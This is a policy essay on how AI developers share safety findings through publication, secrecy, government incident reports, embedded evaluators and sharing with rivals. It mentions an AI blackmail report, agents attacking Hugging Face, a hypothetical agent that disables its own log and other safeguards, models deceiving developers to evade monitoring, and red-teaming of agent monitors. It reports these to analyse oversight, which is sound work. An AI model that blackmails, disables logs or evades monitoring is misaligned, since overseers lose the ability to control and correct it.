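The main objection is that attackers and careless developers can read the paper too. Computer security researchers deal with attackers by warning the affected company first and publishing once it has had time to fix the flaw. This works less well for AI, because a developer may not know how to remove a weakness from a model, and nobody can recall copies of an open model. Careless developers are a harder problem, because they may want a method like Xiaomi's only for the gain in capability.

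Developers can publish a lot without giving attackers much help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The standard is meant to let the public know what the tests measure, how developers run them and how the results affect decisions. A developer can explain all this without printing the dangerous questions, but that is no longer full publication, and outsiders could not repeat the test.

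Publishing can also hurt a company's reputation. After the blackmail report, many news articles treated the behaviour as a fault of Claude in particular.

### Keeping findings in-house

The best argument for secrecy is that a careful developer should keep its lead. If it shares a method that makes agents safer and more useful, a less careful competitor may catch up. The careful developer would then have less time to spend on precautions, as in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. Secrecy also keeps dangerous details from attackers, unless a thief or a departing employee takes them.

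This argument holds only if the careful developer really is ahead, and every developer tends to think it is the careful one. Withholding findings also leads other companies to repeat failures they could have avoided. Disclosing only the serious faults may not prevent this, because a developer often can't tell how serious a fault is without knowing whether competitors' models share it.

It is hard to find out how much safety research stays secret. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Most of the reasons may be innocent, since writing a paper takes weeks and many results are small. But a former policy researcher there said that publishing required a growing number of approvals, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. This is discouraging for purpose-limited sharing, because warnings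 often come without a solution. Anthropic researchers have said they are generally free to publish, although teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These are only a few accounts, most of them anonymous, and conditions may have changed.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers relevant to safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none covered the safety of many agents acting together, models deliberately given faults for study, or systems designed to be safe from the start. A count of papers can't show whether the companies neglected these subjects or studied them and withheld the results. Either way, outsiders had little research from these companies on groups of agents two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

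The best-documented case of tighter rules is Google DeepMind. In April 2025, seven current and former researchers described a stricter review process, according to Elbalad News' *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and several managers had to approve each paper. DeepMind reportedly stopped one paper that found its Gemini model less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another on weaknesses in ChatGPT, the second because it feared seeming to attack OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind replied that it does not block security research but gives the affected company time to fix the flaw before publishing.

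These two papers suit different kinds of disclosure. OpenAI most needed to know about the weaknesses in ChatGPT, so a private warning to the company could have achieved most of the benefit. The comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 was mainly useful to Gemini's customers and the public, and DeepMind had an obvious commercial reason to withhold it.

It is unclear whether the six-month embargo still applies, and more recent signs are mixed. In September 2026 Google started a DeepMind Institute to publish essays on advanced AI. One of the first, according to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, is by two DeepMind safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. They suggest limiting how much computation a model can do in sequence without leaving a readable trace of its reasoning. A company gives up less by publishing an essay like this than by publishing an experimental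 result, because the essay reveals little about the company's models.

Google also decided to move the 90 people who assess Gemini's risks out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), their head, Helen King, promised that publishing research externally would remain important and supported. Several of her staff were worried about their independence and access to the developers.

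Unpublished findings can also get out through former employees, but some DeepMind staff in Britain have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive promised in October 2026 not to enforce the clause against people who leave. The company has dropped the lifetime ban for new employees but has not changed existing contracts.

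### Incident reports to governments

Developers can tell a government more than they would tell a rival, because a government doesn't sell a competing model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, for example, describes the company's voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes that work on AI security. Some reports to governments are compulsory.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

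- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Most findings that competitors could use would not trigger a report. A thief could copy a model's weights without triggering one if nobody got hurt. The hypothetical agent that switches off its log would count only if it did so deceptively and the developer concluded that the risk of catastrophe had risen.

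The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. Developers that sign the code send a first report to the EU's AI Office within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

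Both systems let developers withhold more from the public than from the authorities. SB 53 requires a company to publish safety documents but allows it to cut trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. The company must describe what it has cut and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Under the European code, the AI Office receives a developer's safety framework and model reports in full, except where national security law forbids it. The public may get a summary without sensitive commercial information.

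A competitor therefore learns very little from either system. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary that combines the incident reports and leaves out names, but it will be much too late and too general for a developer to use in checking its own agents.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs should be shared through voluntary exchanges rather than mandatory reports, because a very broad legal duty to report would make the serious cases harder to notice. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members would be subject to such a duty, so they have an interest in making this argument, but airlines' experience with confidential reporting supports it.

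### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can do more than a government office that waits for reports, because it can look for faults the developer has missed. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside large banks and can see their internal data. Holland & Knight point out that such access requires no coordination between competitors.

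The two companies then had to decide what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both were still seeking strict editorial control because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. The terms have since become clearer.

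| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with near-employee access; may publish without approval and dispute redactions in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks | Narrow review; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models undermine controls on them | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
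| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some lessons |

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

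OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have much less access than Altman promised, and that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and that only some can talk to staff. OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

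Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. Britain similarly had to explain its refusals to the Soviet Union, but an evaluator can say that something is missing without inventing a reason.

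Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

The main advantage of evaluators is that they can check a developer's claims. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's risk report on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR had read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic would be very unlikely to give the same material to a competitor such as OpenAI.

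Safety findings and capability details are also hard to separate when an evaluator wants to publish. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. Readers need that analysis to judge the danger, but it could also show a competitor which obstacles to work on first.

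Evaluators are not fully independent either, because the developers choose them and can end their access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used non-public evidence from several competing developers. In it, METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions, and that in some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. Money can also create a conflict. Anthropic will pay Accenture, one of its business partners, for evaluations, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter from evaluators against such ties.

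For a competitor, though, the main problem is that the evaluator may be unable to pass the finding on. To keep trade secrets from leaking, the companies have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would also stop an evaluator from noticing that two companies had the same fault.

METR's own work suggests a partial solution. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who has seen one company's monitor fail can try the same attacks on another's without revealing anything about the first company. But seven months passed between the two reports, and this only helps developers that let the same evaluator in.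 It also makes the evaluator a tempting target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Which findings suit which route

| Route | Speed | Leakage | Who can verify the finding | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Hours for a notice, often months for a paper | Everything, to everyone | Anyone with the means | Nobody |
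| Keeping it in-house | Other developers never hear of it | Little, except through theft or departing staff | Nobody outside | Everyone else |
| Report to a government | Days, if the incident qualifies | Little | The government, if it has the expertise | Competitors and most of the public |
| Embedded evaluator | Weeks or months | Little, if the evaluator is secure | The evaluator, within its access | Competitors, and the public where the developer redacts |
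| Purpose-limited sharing | The same day, if a channel exists | Part of the finding, to direct rivals | Recipients, if they can reproduce it | Outsiders and the public |

Publication seems best for tests and simple practices that reveal little and don't help attackers. Examples include Anthropic's unsolvable hacking exercise and the practice of hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders. Sharing these only with large competitors would deprive smaller developers of them for no good reason.

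Purpose-limited sharing has the clearest advantage for findings that are urgent, useful to several developers and dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak or the methods of intruders who are still trying to steal models. Reporting them to an evaluator would probably be too slow, and a government might have no way to pass the details on to other developers.

Claims that a developer has reason to exaggerate or play down are better reported to an outside evaluator than to competitors. If a company announces that its unreleased model is safe, or that AI has barely accelerated its research, a competitor has a strong interest in whether the claim is true but cannot check it. Evaluators can also examine the training records behind a serious failure, which rivals are unlikely to see.

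Some fixes, such as Xiaomi's procedure for cleaning its training environments, are hard to share without revealing capability details. A developer has a reasonable case for keeping such a method in-house if it warns others about the fault and shares a test for it. The case is weaker if competitors cannot fix the fault themselves and an accident would endanger people outside the industry.

A developer can also use several routes for one finding. In the case of the agent that switches off its log, the developer could warn competitors the same day and send them the test machine. It could then show an evaluator the training records, and publish the test once other companies had protected their logs. If the evaluator discovered that the same training had also taught the agent to disable other safeguards, the developer could add this to its warning.
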